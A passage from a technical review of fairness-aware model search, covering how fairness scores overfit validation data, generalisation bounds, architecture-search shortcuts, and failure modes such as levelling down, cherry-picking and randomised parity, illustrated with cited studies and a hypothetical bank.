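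The search can still improve fairness on new data. In the original experiments, the models Fairband selected were fairer on test data than those Hyperband selected, on all four datasets, including COMPAS. On average, their fairness score was 92.9% higher in relative terms and their accuracy measure was 7.3% lower. In the later experiments on fraud, Cruz and colleagues estimated that Fairband's models would approve 411 more accounts a month for legitimate older applicants than Hyperband's.

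A bank that wants a fairer model than its current one can rely on these results, at least for similar data. If it must reach a fixed score, however, it cannot rely on the validation score, which was above 95 in both COMPAS rows while the test scores were 90.0 and 41.6.

### Bayesian optimisation and random search, compared on fairness

The later experiments allow a comparison that was not possible in the studies of accuracy. Cruz and colleagues ran random search and TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator), a form of Bayesian optimisation, and weighted fairness and predictive performance equally in both. The training budget allowed 24 full trainings with either method, compared with 143 configurations for Fairband.

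| Fairness score, validation → test | Random search | TPE |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account fraud | 64.1 → 68.6 | 76.9 → 80.0 |
| Adult | 79.4 → 78.6 | 82.2 → 80.7 |
| Donors Choose | 97.0 → 79.5 | 96.3 → 79.1 |
| COMPAS, false positive rate of 10% | 77.4 → 67.8 | 81.8 → 69.5 |

From validation to test, the two methods lost almost the same amount on Donors Choose. On the other datasets, TPE lost 0.7 to 2.7 points more, but the models it selected were still fairer on the test set. This resembles the results for accuracy, where Bayesian optimisation tended to give a slightly better model with a slightly more inflated score. The comparison is a weak test of adaptive overfitting, though, because TPE can make little use of earlier results in only 24 trials.

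Even a small search can produce a misleading pass. With only 24 candidates, both methods fell about 17 points on Donors Choose, from validation scores of 96 and 97 to just below 80. Fairband lost less than that with 143 candidates.

### Tuning on the smallest group

Some searches aim to improve results for the worst-off group instead of closing the gap between groups. This avoids rewarding a model for treating the better-off group worse, but the score often depends on the smallest group in the data. Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2025) had this problem when tuning M²FGB, a version of boosted decision trees that gives extra weight to the group with the highest loss.

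They split each of four datasets into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data. Each search drew 100 random configurations and chose one by a weighted sum of overall performance and the worst group's performance. When they measured performance by accuracy, they found that the search overfitted the validation data, which made it hard to get good fairness scores on the test data. They blame the small number of people in the smallest group. They don't report the size of the drop, but their group sizes give a rough idea of how noisy the scores were.

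| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Approximate size in validation | Standard error if accuracy is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 78 | 26 | 9.0 points |
| COMPAS | 256 | 85 | 5.0 points |
| ENEM (Brazilian school exams) | 299 | 100 | 4.6 points |
| ACSIncome (US census) | 28,599 | 9,500 | 0.5 points |

If 100 equally good configurations had independent errors, the best score for the 26 people in German Credit would be about 22 points too high on average. Real configurations make similar mistakes, so the true figure is probably much smaller, but considerable overfitting is still possible. The explanation doesn't work for ACSIncome, where even the smallest group has thousands of people in the validation set. Pereira and colleagues also found that ordinary boosted trees did about as well as M²FGB by this measure, and suggest that reducing everyone's loss had already helped the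 worst-off group, which seems the better explanation for ACSIncome.

In a related experiment on predicting exam scores, putting more weight on the worst group's error during tuning increased that group's error on the test data. Pereira and colleagues suspect that the models could not generalise to a small subgroup.

The method did better when it was tuned for the worst group's true positive rate. On all four datasets, putting more weight on fairness generally improved that rate on test data. Part of this improvement is trivial, because on three of the datasets a high enough weight produced models that gave everyone a positive prediction. Such a model has a true positive rate of 100% on any dataset, including new data.

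Two features of the design may make the test results look more reliable than they are. The splits kept the same mix of outcomes within each group, so the validation and test sets resembled each other more than two random samples would. The 1,000 repetitions also drew their candidates from a pool of models already trained, apparently on a single split. The very narrow confidence intervals therefore reflect variation in which configurations a search drew, but not in which people were in each set.

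More trials can widen the gap between optimistic and pessimistic test results on a dataset as small as German Credit. In an experiment on precision and recall with that dataset, Feurer and colleagues found that the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic test hypervolumes, which they call the approximation gap, grew from 0.021 with 200 configurations to 0.066 with 500.

### Which scores the studies report

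To measure how much a search overstates fairness, a reader needs the winning pipeline's fairness scores on the data used to select it and on held-out data. Of the fairness-aware search studies described so far, only the two on Fairband report both.

| Study | Data used to choose the winner | Winner's fairness on that data | Winner's fairness on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz and colleagues (2020) | One validation set | Reported | Reported |
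| Cruz and colleagues (2021) | One validation set | Reported | Reported |
| Perrone and colleagues (2021) | 30% of the records | Reported | No held-out set in the main experiments |
| Pereira and colleagues (2025) | 20% of the records | Not reported | Reported |
| Giovanelli and colleagues (2026) | Cross-validation | Reported | No set outside the cross-validation described |
| Simões and Correia (2026) | A validation split within four of five folds | Not reported | Reported |

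A test score is enough for deciding whether to use a model. Setting a limit for a future search also requires knowing how much to discount a validation score. Newer studies don't provide this information, though those with a test set must have computed both the validation and test scores. The experiments by Perrone and colleagues provide only a validation score, which isn't enough for either decision.

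### Constraints that hold only on the training data

A fairness constraint can also fail on new people because of overfitting during training, before any search. There is more evidence on this, but it concerns a different process. Training adjusts thousands of model parameters until the constraint holds, whereas a search only picks among finished models.

*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) measured whether fairness constraints hold on new data, using four datasets. On Communities and Crime, where the model predicted which communities have high crime, no group's false positive rate could exceed the overall rate. On a private Google dataset of business listings, the constraints covered accuracy and recall across countries and types of business. On Adult, each group's rate of positive predictions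 had to be at least 80% of the overall rate. On COMPAS, no group's true positive rate could be more than 5% above the overall rate.

The table shows the largest violation of any constraint, averaged over 100 runs. A value of zero or less means the model met every constraint.

| Dataset | Training and test records | Trained without constraints, test data | Trained with constraints, training data | Trained with constraints, test data |
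|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,459 and 499 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Business listings | 11,560 and 3,856 | 0.278 | 0.026 | 0.073 |
| Adult | 32,561 and 16,281 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.011 |
| COMPAS | 4,110 and 2,026 | 0.046 | −0.005 | 0.038 |

On the first three datasets, the constraints removed most of the violation even on test data, though a small violation remained, about one percentage point on Adult. On COMPAS, the constraints helped very little because the unconstrained model was only 0.004 over the limit on its training data, which left almost nothing to correct during training.

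Memorisation may explain this. The COMPAS model was a neural network that was wrong about 22% of the training records and 35% of the test records. A network that memorised its training data completely would identify every reoffender in every group, so its equal opportunity gap there would be zero, whatever it did with new people. Cotter and colleagues deliberately used networks more complex than the task needed because such networks overfit, so the COMPAS figures are closer to a stress test than to normal practice. (Their main contribution is a way to reduce the problem by enforcing the constraints on separate data, which belongs with the other remedies discussed later.)

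In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on different amounts of data from COMPAS and Adult, both in the ordinary way and with several methods that penalise unfairness, and compared the fairness gap on training and test data. On COMPAS, every method was less fair on test data than on training data, most noticeably when there was little training data. Some fairness methods slightly reduced this difference, while others made it worse, sometimes doubling it compared with ordinary training.

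The methods in that last result did not necessarily produce less fair models. A method can halve the gap on test data and still have a larger difference between training and test if it reduces the training gap even further. A user can compare the fairness of models by their test gaps and use the difference to judge how far to trust the training score.

Laakom and colleagues also derived a bound on the expected difference for demographic parity. The bound gets larger when the trained model depends more on the particular people in the training set, and when one group is much smaller than the other. Based on this, they took half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 training records from COMPAS, this reduced the average test gap between men and women from 0.026 to 0.003 for one method and from 0.098 to 0.008 for another.

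A gap of 0.003 is suspiciously small. COMPAS has about 6,000 records, and even if all of them were in the test set, a fair model that predicted yes for half the people would show an average gap of at least 0.01 by chance. The measure uses the model's scores, not yes-or-no decisions, so an average of 0.003 suggests that the scores barely differed between people. The comparison doesn't include accuracy, so it can't show whether the model was still useful.

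### A bound for searches that use earlier scores

Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, proved a bound on the demographic parity gap that also covers searches in which later candidates depend on earlier scores. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Here, it is how much the chosen model reveals about the group membership and features of the n people it was scored on. If this is less than κ, then

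average error of the measured gap ≤ (1/p_A + 1/p_B) · √[ (κ + ln 2) / (2n) ]

where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population. The theorem says that a measured gap is reliable when κ is small compared with n and neither group is very rare.

κ is easy to bound when the candidates don't depend on the validation data. Picking one of K fixed candidates reveals at most ln K, which is 6.2 for 500 candidates. For the bank's 1,000 validation records, with 20% of applicants in group B, the bound on the average error is 6.25 × √(6.9/2,000) = 0.37. Lowering that bound to 0.05 would take about 54,000 validation records.

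For an adaptive search, the information revealed at each step adds up. If each of 500 steps revealed only 0.1, the total would be 50 and the bound would be about 1.0, which is uninformative because the gap cannot be larger than 1. The theorem also covers a search that stops early or returns an earlier candidate, as long as the total includes all the information that influenced those decisions.

The bound is much looser than necessary in simple cases. For the same 500 fixed candidates, the older bound described earlier gives a margin of 0.18 on the demographic parity gap, and it holds with 95% confidence instead of on average. The new bound also exaggerates the effect of rare groups. Going from two equal groups to a 99-to-1 split multiplies the bound by about 25, but it multiplies the standard error by only about five if both groups have similar approval rates. Zamani and colleagues nevertheless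 say that the dependence on group size is not an artefact of their method.

They also point out that a large bound is inconclusive, since a particular search may do far better than the bound. Nobody has measured κ for a search like FairBO, so for now the theorem is more useful for showing what reliability depends on than for certifying a model. The theorem also allows for a model that reveals almost nothing about who belongs to which group but has memorised people's other features. Such a model's measured fairness may not hold for other people.

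### When the new people are different

All these bounds, and almost all the experiments, assume that the new data come from the same population as the original data. Black and colleagues also tested models on data from a different population. They trained four types of model on mortgage applications from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and tested them on applications from a more rural part of the region. They also trained models on census income data from California and tested them on data from Tennessee. As before, they trained the models to reduce the demographic parity gap.

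The gap was larger in the new place for all eight combinations of model and dataset. For logistic regression on mortgages, it rose from 8.7 to 30.6 percentage points, and for the support vector machine on income, it rose from 3.3 to 11.5. The income test sets had about 9,800 people in California and 3,400 in Tennessee, so chance is unlikely to explain an 8-point increase.

On both datasets, the model that looked fairest in the original place was not the fairest in the new one. Better validation on the original population would not have revealed this, since the fairness gaps there may have been measured quite accurately. The direction of the change is also unpredictable. Black and colleagues cite earlier work on US census data in which moving a model from one state to another could make it more or less fair, so a bank cannot protect itself by assuming that fairness will fall by a fixed amount.

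## Neural architecture search for fairer models

The bank has enough compute to train every configuration its search proposes. In a search over the structure of a large neural network, fully training every candidate usually takes too much compute, so the search ranks most candidates by a quicker estimate of how they would perform. A candidate's fairness score can then be wrong because the network isn't fully trained, as well as because of who is in the validation set.

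Dhanush M and Joseph (2026), in *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search*, give an idea of the cost. Their search for an image classifier built up a pool of 3,590 architectures. Training the chosen one to its best result took 133 hours on one graphics processor, so doing the same for the whole pool would have taken about 55 years. Searches avoid this in several ways:

- They train each candidate for a few epochs (passes through the data) and continue only with the best.
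- They train one large network, a supernet, that contains all the candidates. Candidates with a component in common share its weights, so the search can score each one without training it separately.
- They train a small sample of candidates and fit a statistical model that predicts the scores of the rest. Some predictors need no training at all.

With shared weights, Dhanush M and Joseph could score a candidate in 2.8 minutes. They describe such a score as the network's accuracy after independent training, plus an error b caused by sharing, plus noise. Applying this to each group separately gives

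measured gap = true gap + (b_A − b_B) + noise

If weight sharing lowers accuracy equally for both groups, it doesn't affect the accuracy gap between them. If it lowers group B's accuracy more in some architectures than in others, the search will rank the architectures wrongly, and a larger validation set won't correct the ranking. The error can be large, since the best shared-weight accuracy in their search was 41%, while the finalists all reached about 91% after 50 epochs of independent training.

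(In this field "fairness" sometimes has nothing to do with people. The "operation fairness" in *DASViT* (2025) means that no type of network operation dominates the search.)

### A search for fairer face recognition

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, searched for face recognition networks that are accurate and work equally well for men and women. They call this the first architecture search for fairness, but *The Larger The Fairer?* (2022) had proposed one eight months earlier for skin images on small devices.

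Their networks match a photo to the most similar other photo in the dataset, and a match to a different person counts as an error. The rank of a photo is the number of photos of other people that the network places closer to it than any other photo of the same person. The fairness measure, rank disparity, is the absolute difference between the average ranks for men and women.

A few very bad errors can account for most of this measure. One of their networks had an error of 3.25% and a rank disparity of 2.18. If half the photos show women, the network can be wrong on at most 6.5% of either group's photos, so the errors in the worse-served group must have an average rank above 30.

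Dooley and colleagues first trained 29 existing architectures, in 355 runs, on two datasets of celebrity photos, CelebA and VGGFace2. Among networks with an error below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2, so picking the most accurate network is a poor way to find a fair one.

The paper's search space is based on the Dual Path Network (DPN), which had the lowest error on both CelebA and VGGFace2. DPN's repeating block has three operations, each with nine options in the search, giving 729 possible architectures. The search also chose the loss function, the optimiser and the learning rate. It used multi-objective Bayesian optimisation to reduce error and rank disparity together, training candidates for 25 epochs at first and up to 100 if they did well. Each dataset had its own search. Three networks were selected for CelebA and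 one for VGGFace2, and each was retrained with three seeds. The paper doesn't report how many configurations the searches tried, which makes it hard to estimate how much selection inflated the chosen networks' validation scores.

| Training data | Network | Error | Rank disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | Searched network 301 | 3.66% | 0.23 |
| VGGFace2 | DPN | 3.56% | 0.27 |
| VGGFace2 | ReXNet | 4.09% | 0.27 |
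| CelebA | Searched network 680 | 3.22% | 1.96 |
| CelebA | Searched network 000 | 3.25% | 2.18 |
| CelebA | Searched network 010 | 4.14% | 2.27 |
| CelebA | ArcFace | 11.30% | 4.60 |

The gain on VGGFace2 is small. Another table in the paper lists DPN's error as 3.98%, and network 301 is better than DPN on both measures only with that higher figure. The gain on CelebA is larger, but the ArcFace baseline looks weak here, since the paper gives its error as 4.35% elsewhere.

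Dooley and colleagues also applied three standard bias-mitigation methods to the existing networks. One flips some training labels for the better-served group, another varies the training margin by group, and the third removes sensitive information from the network's features. The lowest rank disparity these methods achieved was 0.25 on VGGFace2, with an error of at least 4.75%, and 2.70 on CelebA, with an error of 13.56%. The networks found by search had lower rank disparity and lower error.

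Combining the search with label flipping gave a rank disparity of 0.03 for network 000, which the paper presents as a 98.9% improvement. I would give this number little weight because it is the lowest of nine such combinations on CelebA, and label flipping raised the disparity of network 010 from 2.27 to 5.46 and of network 680 from 1.96 to 4.50.

The searched networks kept most of their advantage on test data. On the CelebA validation set, they beat every existing network of reasonable accuracy on both measures. On the test set, one version of DPN joined the Pareto front, but its error was 13%, compared with 3% to 4% for the searched networks.

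The result depended somewhat on the fairness measure. Network 301 was the fairest on four of five measures, including rank disparity, when compared with networks found by two other search methods on VGGFace2. It was the least fair of the three on the fifth measure, which is based on the ratio of men's and women's error rates.

### Other datasets and other attributes

Dooley and colleagues then tested the trained networks on datasets not used in the search. On RFW, which has race labels, the networks found by the search were on the Pareto front for all five fairness measures. On AgeDB, they measured the largest disparity between any two of four age groups.

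| Training data | Network | Accuracy on AgeDB | Largest age disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | Searched network 301 | 80.0% | 18.8 |
| VGGFace2 | DPN, trained with SGD | 71.9% | 22.5 |
| VGGFace2 | DPN, trained with AdamW | 61.3% | 21.1 |
| CelebA | Searched network 000 | 80.2% | 19.6 |
| CelebA | Searched network 680 | 79.9% | 20.1 |
| CelebA | Searched network 010 | 80.4% | 26.5 |
| CelebA | DPN with CosFace | 65.6% | 27.2 |

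These results show that the searched networks' advantage was not only due to which photos were in the validation sets. The advantage also wasn't limited to gender, the only attribute the search used. A further experiment suggests a reason. A classifier could guess a person's gender from the last layer of network 301 with 70% accuracy, compared with 86% to 91% for three versions of DPN.

The tests reused the trained weights, so they do not show whether the architectures themselves are fairer. A company that trained architecture 301 on its own photos would get a different network, and the experiment did not test whether the advantage would return after training on a new population. Higher accuracy may also explain part of the difference in age disparity, though probably not all of it, since networks 000 and 010 were almost equally accurate but had disparities of 19.6 and 26.5.

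Even the smallest age disparity in the table, 18.8, is still large.

The race results depend on RFW's labels, which contain errors. In *Benchmarking Fairness in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), one network's accuracy on white people in RFW was 32.6% with the original labels and 87.0% after cleaning. That benchmark used a different type of network, so it doesn't show that cleaning would change the ranking of Dooley and colleagues' networks.

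### When the search score improves and the network gets worse

DARTS, a popular architecture search method that uses gradient descent, has a well-documented failure that ordinary hyperparameter tuning doesn't share. For each connection in the network, DARTS mixes all the possible operations in adjustable proportions instead of choosing one. It alternates between fitting the network's weights to training data and fitting the proportions to validation data. At the end it keeps only the strongest operations, and the user trains the resulting network from scratch.

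In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) tested DARTS on a space of 81 architectures they had already evaluated. DARTS got close to the best one, but after about 40 epochs it moved to worse ones, while the validation error of the mixed network did not get worse. In another space, which included an operation that replaces its input with random noise, DARTS chose that operation for five of eight connections. *DARTS+* (2019) describes a related "collapse", in which long searches select too many connections that pass their input along unchanged.

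Zela and colleagues link the failure to sharp minima, where validation error is low for one exact mixture of operations but rises steeply around it. Discarding all but the strongest operations moves the network away from that mixture. Across 24 architectures, their measure of sharpness correlated with test error at 0.87. They stopped the search when sharpness rose quickly, which cut test error on CIFAR-10 from 6.95% to 4.17% in the space with the noise operation. Stopping when the validation score got worse would not have worked, because the score kept improving.

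Zhang (2021), in *Delve into the Performance Degradation of Differentiable Architecture Search*, disputes that this is simply overfitting to the validation set and links it to a bias in how the search selects operations. Swapping the learning-rate schedules of the weights and the proportions largely fixed the problem in Zhang's experiments. The choice of remedy depends on the explanation, but either way the user can't rely on the search score to detect the failure.

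### How well the shortcuts rank networks

Shared weights can also rank architectures in the wrong order, which *Universal Neural Architecture Space* (2025) calls "ranking disorder". How often this happens varies a lot. In *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (2021), the shared network's accuracy had little correlation with the search's final result on two of three benchmarks, and a correlation of 0.52 on the third. *How Does Supernet Help in Neural Architecture Search?* (2020) found that shared-weight scores sometimes correlated more strongly with a network's size than with its true performance.

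Other experiments found good agreement between rankings from shared weights and rankings from independent training. *Breaking Robustness Barriers in Cognitive Diagnosis* (2026) compared 50 random architectures for modelling students' knowledge and found that the two rankings were almost the same. *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records* (2026) compared 150 architectures per task on hospital records and also found that shared weights preserved the ranking.

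The evidence on the other shortcuts is similarly mixed. *PrototypeNAS* (2026) tested four training-free predictors for networks on microcontrollers. At least one predictor ranked networks well on each dataset, but none did so on all of them. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) found that the rank correlation between results after short and longer training was 0.90 among 20 random architectures and 0.73 among 20 proposed by a trained search method.

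The lower figure may be more relevant to a finished search, which chooses among good candidates that differ only slightly. Dhanush M and Joseph independently trained their five finalists for image classification, whose shared-weight scores were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.36, and the network with the best shared-weight score came third after independent training. Five networks are too few for a precise estimate, but the result shows why a search should retrain several finalists instead of only the top one.

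In the second experiment, on labelling every pixel in street scenes, longer training changed the ranking again. One candidate led under shared weights and after 50,000 training steps, but after 150,000 steps it was a percentage point behind the existing reference network. The eventual winner had ranked last of the five under shared weights.

### The same shortcuts with a fairness score

None of these comparisons ranked networks by a fairness score, so they don't show how often a shortcut picks the wrong network for fairness. The closest result comes from the street-scene experiment, where 20% of the search reward was the average score on the worst fifth of images, a rough parallel to rewarding performance for the worst-off group. The final network still scored 0.37 points lower than the reference network on the worst fifth, though it scored 0.33 points higher overall. The shared weights may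 not have caused the drop, because the later selection rounds used only the overall score and each network had only one full training run.

Group scores can also change quickly early in training. In the spiking-network benchmark, one network's accuracy for African faces varied between 90.6% and 98.5% during its first ten epochs on a cleaned dataset. A search that compared fairness gaps at that stage would get different results depending on the epoch, unless the other groups' accuracy changed in the same way.

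Dooley and colleagues reduced this problem by fully retraining the networks their search selected, with several seeds, before measuring them. Retraining corrects the scores of those networks, but it can't recover a fair network that the search dropped after 25 epochs.

### Later searches, from census data to small devices

In *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS*, Das and Dooley (2023) applied the same approach to Adult, COMPAS and a newer census dataset, with even shorter trials of one to ten epochs. Searching for accuracy alone sometimes gave networks that were slightly more accurate but much less fair. Das and Dooley dropped the simplest type of network from their main experiments because many of its configurations reached only trivial accuracy.

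In medical imaging, *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (2024) searches over data processing, training method and architecture together, and reports a 65.59% improvement in fairness with some loss of accuracy. That percentage alone doesn't show how much of the improvement would hold for new patients. *FairCompressAgent* (2026) addresses the related problem of compressing networks for reprogrammable chips while accounting for fairness.

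In *MoENAS*, Mecharbat, Marchisio and colleagues (2025) searched for small networks that detect whether a photo contains a person. Each candidate had nine layers with one to eight "experts" per layer (alternative sub-networks that handle different inputs), which gives about 134 million combinations. They trained 127 networks and used the results to predict the accuracy, fairness and robustness of others. Their fairest network had an accuracy gap of 5.6 percentage points between the lightest and darkest of ten skin tones. The gap averaged 14.1 points for existing small networks and was 9.2 for the best of them.

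Mecharbat and colleagues trained the networks on one dataset, COCO, and measured fairness on another, FACET. The search's objectives included accuracy and fairness on FACET, so FACET was in effect a validation set, not a test on new data. This gave the new networks an advantage over the existing ones on fairness. A small difference between COCO validation accuracy and FACET accuracy was also an objective, and they call this difference overfitting. The difference of only 0.21 points for their fairest network is therefore weak evidence that it generalises. FACET has about 32,000 images, so they could have used part of it for the search and kept the rest for a final measurement of the skin-tone gap.

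## Meeting the metric without treating people better

A model that rejects every applicant has demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps of zero, and both stay at zero on any new sample. On the Adult income dataset, always answering "no" is also about 76.3% accurate. In the run from Perrone and colleagues described earlier, random search found no model within the 0.05 limit that was more accurate than this.

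Adversarial debiasing, one of the specialised methods in the same paper, may also have produced a model that always answers "no". With a limit of 0.1, its average error on Adult was 23.7%, the same as for always answering "no", and the error hardly varied between runs. A constant model would explain the match, but this is a guess because the paper doesn't give approval rates.

Stricter definitions of fairness don't exclude constant models either. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed that similar people should have similar chances of each outcome. A model that treats everyone identically always satisfies this definition, so they combine it with a measure of how useful the decisions are.

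### Less reliance on the group, or less prediction?

Perrone and colleagues also found a link between regularisation and the fairness gap in models other than random forests. For boosted trees, the most influential setting was a penalty on the weights or the number of boosting rounds, and for neural networks it was the initial learning rate. When they fixed the most influential setting at its default, fewer random configurations met the fairness limit on the Adult dataset. Regularisation might shrink the gap by making the model rely less on group membership, or by making it less predictive overall.

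They support the more favourable explanation with a linear model that approves anyone whose score is at least zero. Suppose group membership is unrelated to the other features, and being in group 1 instead of group 0 adds w to a person's score. Group membership then changes the decision only for people just below the threshold:

demographic parity gap = P(−w ≤ score < 0 given group 0)

A smaller w narrows this band, but regularisation shrinks the other weights too. If it halves every weight, the band is half as wide and everyone's score is half as far from the threshold, so no decision changes. The gap shrinks if w falls faster than the other weights, which can happen when a penalty removes weak features. It also shrinks if the model has an unpenalised constant term, because everyone's score then drifts to the same side of the threshold.

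Accuracy is a partial test. FairBO's linear models had an error of 17.5% on Adult with a fairness limit of 0.1. Always predicting "no" would give an error of 23.7%, so the models weren't constant. But a model could also reach 17.5% by predicting "yes" for only 7.75% of people and being right about 90% of them, which would find fewer than a third of the high earners. If it predicted "yes" for 10% of men and 3% of women, its gap of 0.07 would be within the limit.

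The ratio between the groups' rates is more informative than the difference. Suppose a lightly regularised model predicts "yes" for 24% of men and 8% of women, and heavier regularisation reduces the gap from 16 percentage points to 4.

| | Men | Women | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regularisation | 24% | 8% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Heavy, and the model predicts less | 6% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.33 |
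| Heavy, and the model relies less on the group | 18% | 14% | 0.04 | 0.78 |

Perrone and colleagues report gaps and accuracy but not each group's rate, so their experiments can't separate the two explanations. Both probably contribute.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates it with a model that predicts lung cancer. In a version with invented numbers, the model screens two groups of 10,000 patients each, and 100 people in each group will develop cancer. It flags 80 of them in group A and 60 in group B, so the true positive rates are 0.8 and 0.6.

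The model could close the gap by flagging fewer people in group A. If one in ten of the people it stops flagging would have developed cancer, it must drop 200 people to lower group A's rate to 0.6. It could also flag more people in group B. If only one in 20 of the people it adds would develop cancer, it must add 400 to raise group B's rate to 0.8.

| | Original | Levelled down | Levelled up |
|---|---|---|---|
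| Cancers found in group A | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Cancers found in group B | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in accuracy, in points | | +0.8 | −1.8 |

Levelling down misses 20 more cancers and helps nobody in group B, but it avoids 180 false alarms, so accuracy goes up. A search that maximises accuracy under a limit on the gap would choose the levelled-down model. A Pareto search would discard the other two models, because both are less accurate and neither has a smaller gap.

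Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to what parity metrics leave unspecified. Equal opportunity, for example, requires groups to have equal true positive rates but doesn't set what that rate should be. When the model is chosen for accuracy, the rate is whichever one keeps accuracy highest, and changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy least. Refusing a borrower with a 52% chance of repaying reduces the expected number of correct decisions by only 0.04, as does approving one with a 48% chance. The most accurate way to reach parity is therefore usually to take borderline approvals away from one group and give some to the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues expect the same result when a data scientist tries many design changes and keeps the most accurate model under a disparity limit, which is what a constrained pipeline search does.

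When the introductory example from the Fairlearn toolkit was run on the Adult dataset with deeper decision trees than the original, the better-off group's rate fell and the worse-off group's rate rose. This happened whether the runs equalised approval rates, true positive rates or true negative rates. An example from IBM's fairness toolkit gave similar results. These runs don't show whether the better-off group had to lose for the other to gain, as it would if a bank had a fixed number of loans to give.

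To find out, they set a separate threshold for each group on the Adult dataset and required a minimum approval rate instead of equal rates. The lower group's rate rose to match the higher group's, which didn't fall. So the loss was avoidable, although avoiding it reduced accuracy somewhat. The demonstration used training data because noise in the test data would have made the plots harder to read. A minimum rate can also be met trivially, by approving everyone.

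Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, applied existing fairness methods to classifiers that recognise attributes such as eyeglasses in the CelebA photos, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Compared with ordinary training, the methods lowered accuracy for both the better-served and the worse-served group. All but one also lowered the true positive rate, even though many aimed to equalise it.

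Their own method, which adds synthetic training images for the worse-served group, had the opposite effect. With 10,000 training images, it raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6% and the worse-served group's accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the equal opportunity gap widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A search for the smallest gap would have rejected these small gains. Accuracy and the gap can also improve together. When they divided people by both gender and the attribute being predicted, and used 160,000 training images, the worst group's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the gap between men and women fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by the error rate of its worst-served group instead of the difference between groups.

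### Approving the wrong people

Demographic parity requires a model to approve each group at the same rate, but it doesn't restrict which members of the group are approved. *Fairness Through Awareness* describes how someone could exploit this by choosing unqualified members of a group and later citing their failure as a reason to discriminate, a "self-fulfilling prophecy". It also gives an example without bad intent, in which the most talented students go into science in one culture and into finance in another. An employer that doesn't know this and recruits only from economics will pick the less talented students from the first culture, even if it hires equally from both.

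A pipeline search could make the same mistake by selecting a model that has learned its patterns mostly from the larger group. In the bank's original table, the model approves 96 people in group B, of whom 84 repay. If it approved 96 people in that group at random instead, only about 58 would repay. The demographic parity gap would stay the same, but about 26 reliable borrowers would lose their loans to people who default. The change would show up in the equal opportunity gap, because group B's true positive rate would fall from 0.70 to 0.48.

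In *Cherry on the Cake*, Favier and Calders (2024) asked whether optimisation can force a model to choose badly. By their definition, a model cherry-picks if it approves one person while refusing someone in the same group who is more likely to succeed. They proved that for demographic parity and equal opportunity, there is always an optimal solution that doesn't cherry-pick. It sets a threshold for each group and approves everyone above it.

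This isn't true of every metric. Precision is the share of approved people who succeed, and some policies require it to be equal across groups. Favier and Calders imagine a university that admits women more strictly than men, so that 45 of the 50 women it admits graduate, compared with 60% of the men. To equalise the rates, it could lower the threshold for women and admit 150 more, half of whom graduate, so that 120 out of 200 women do, or 60%. Or it could admit 25 women who are certain to drop out, which gives 45 out of 75, also 60%. The second option is optimal if the university wants to admit as few extra students as possible. Lowering the threshold would be more accurate here, but Favier and Calders proved that for a broad class of metrics, including precision, there are groups and objectives for which every optimal model cherry-picks in this way.

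Equalised odds can force bad choices too. Each group has a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Favier and Calders recount a result by Hardt and colleagues that if the two groups' curves don't cross, no model can satisfy equalised odds without cherry-picking. Because the model predicts one group better, it can only equalise the rates by making worse decisions about that group.

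In a summary of *When Fairness Optimization Goes Wrong*, Favier and Calders recommend building a model whose predicted probabilities are accurate and only then adjusting the thresholds to meet a fairness criterion. They would use fairness metrics to describe a model, not as a target for optimisation.

### Fair only on average

Some methods reach parity by randomizing some decisions. In the bank's table, the true positive rate is 0.80 for group A and 0.70 for group B. If the bank refuses one in eight of group A's approved applicants at random, both rates become 0.70. The expected gap is zero, including for new applicants, but 60 of the 480 reliable borrowers approved in group A lose their loans.

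Other methods return a mixture of models and pick one at random for each applicant. If one model favours group A by 0.10 and another favours group B by 0.10, using each half the time gives an average gap of zero, although neither model meets the bank's limit of 0.05. The bank has to deploy the whole mixture to keep the average at zero. Perrone and colleagues list this randomness as a drawback of several fairness methods, because the same applicant could get a loan one day and a refusal the next. FairBO avoids the problem by returning a single model, unless the pipeline it tunes is random.

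Randomness can be fair. *Fairness Through Awareness* uses it to give two nearly identical people similar chances instead of treating them in opposite ways. But the bank's random refusals would be unfair under the paper's definition, because an approved applicant in group A has an 87.5% chance of getting the loan, while an equally promising one in group B is certain to get it.

### Hidden unfairness where groups overlap

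A model can be fair by race and fair by sex without being fair to Black women. The table below shows how many people a model approves from each of four hypothetical groups, which are the same size and equally likely to repay.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Black | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

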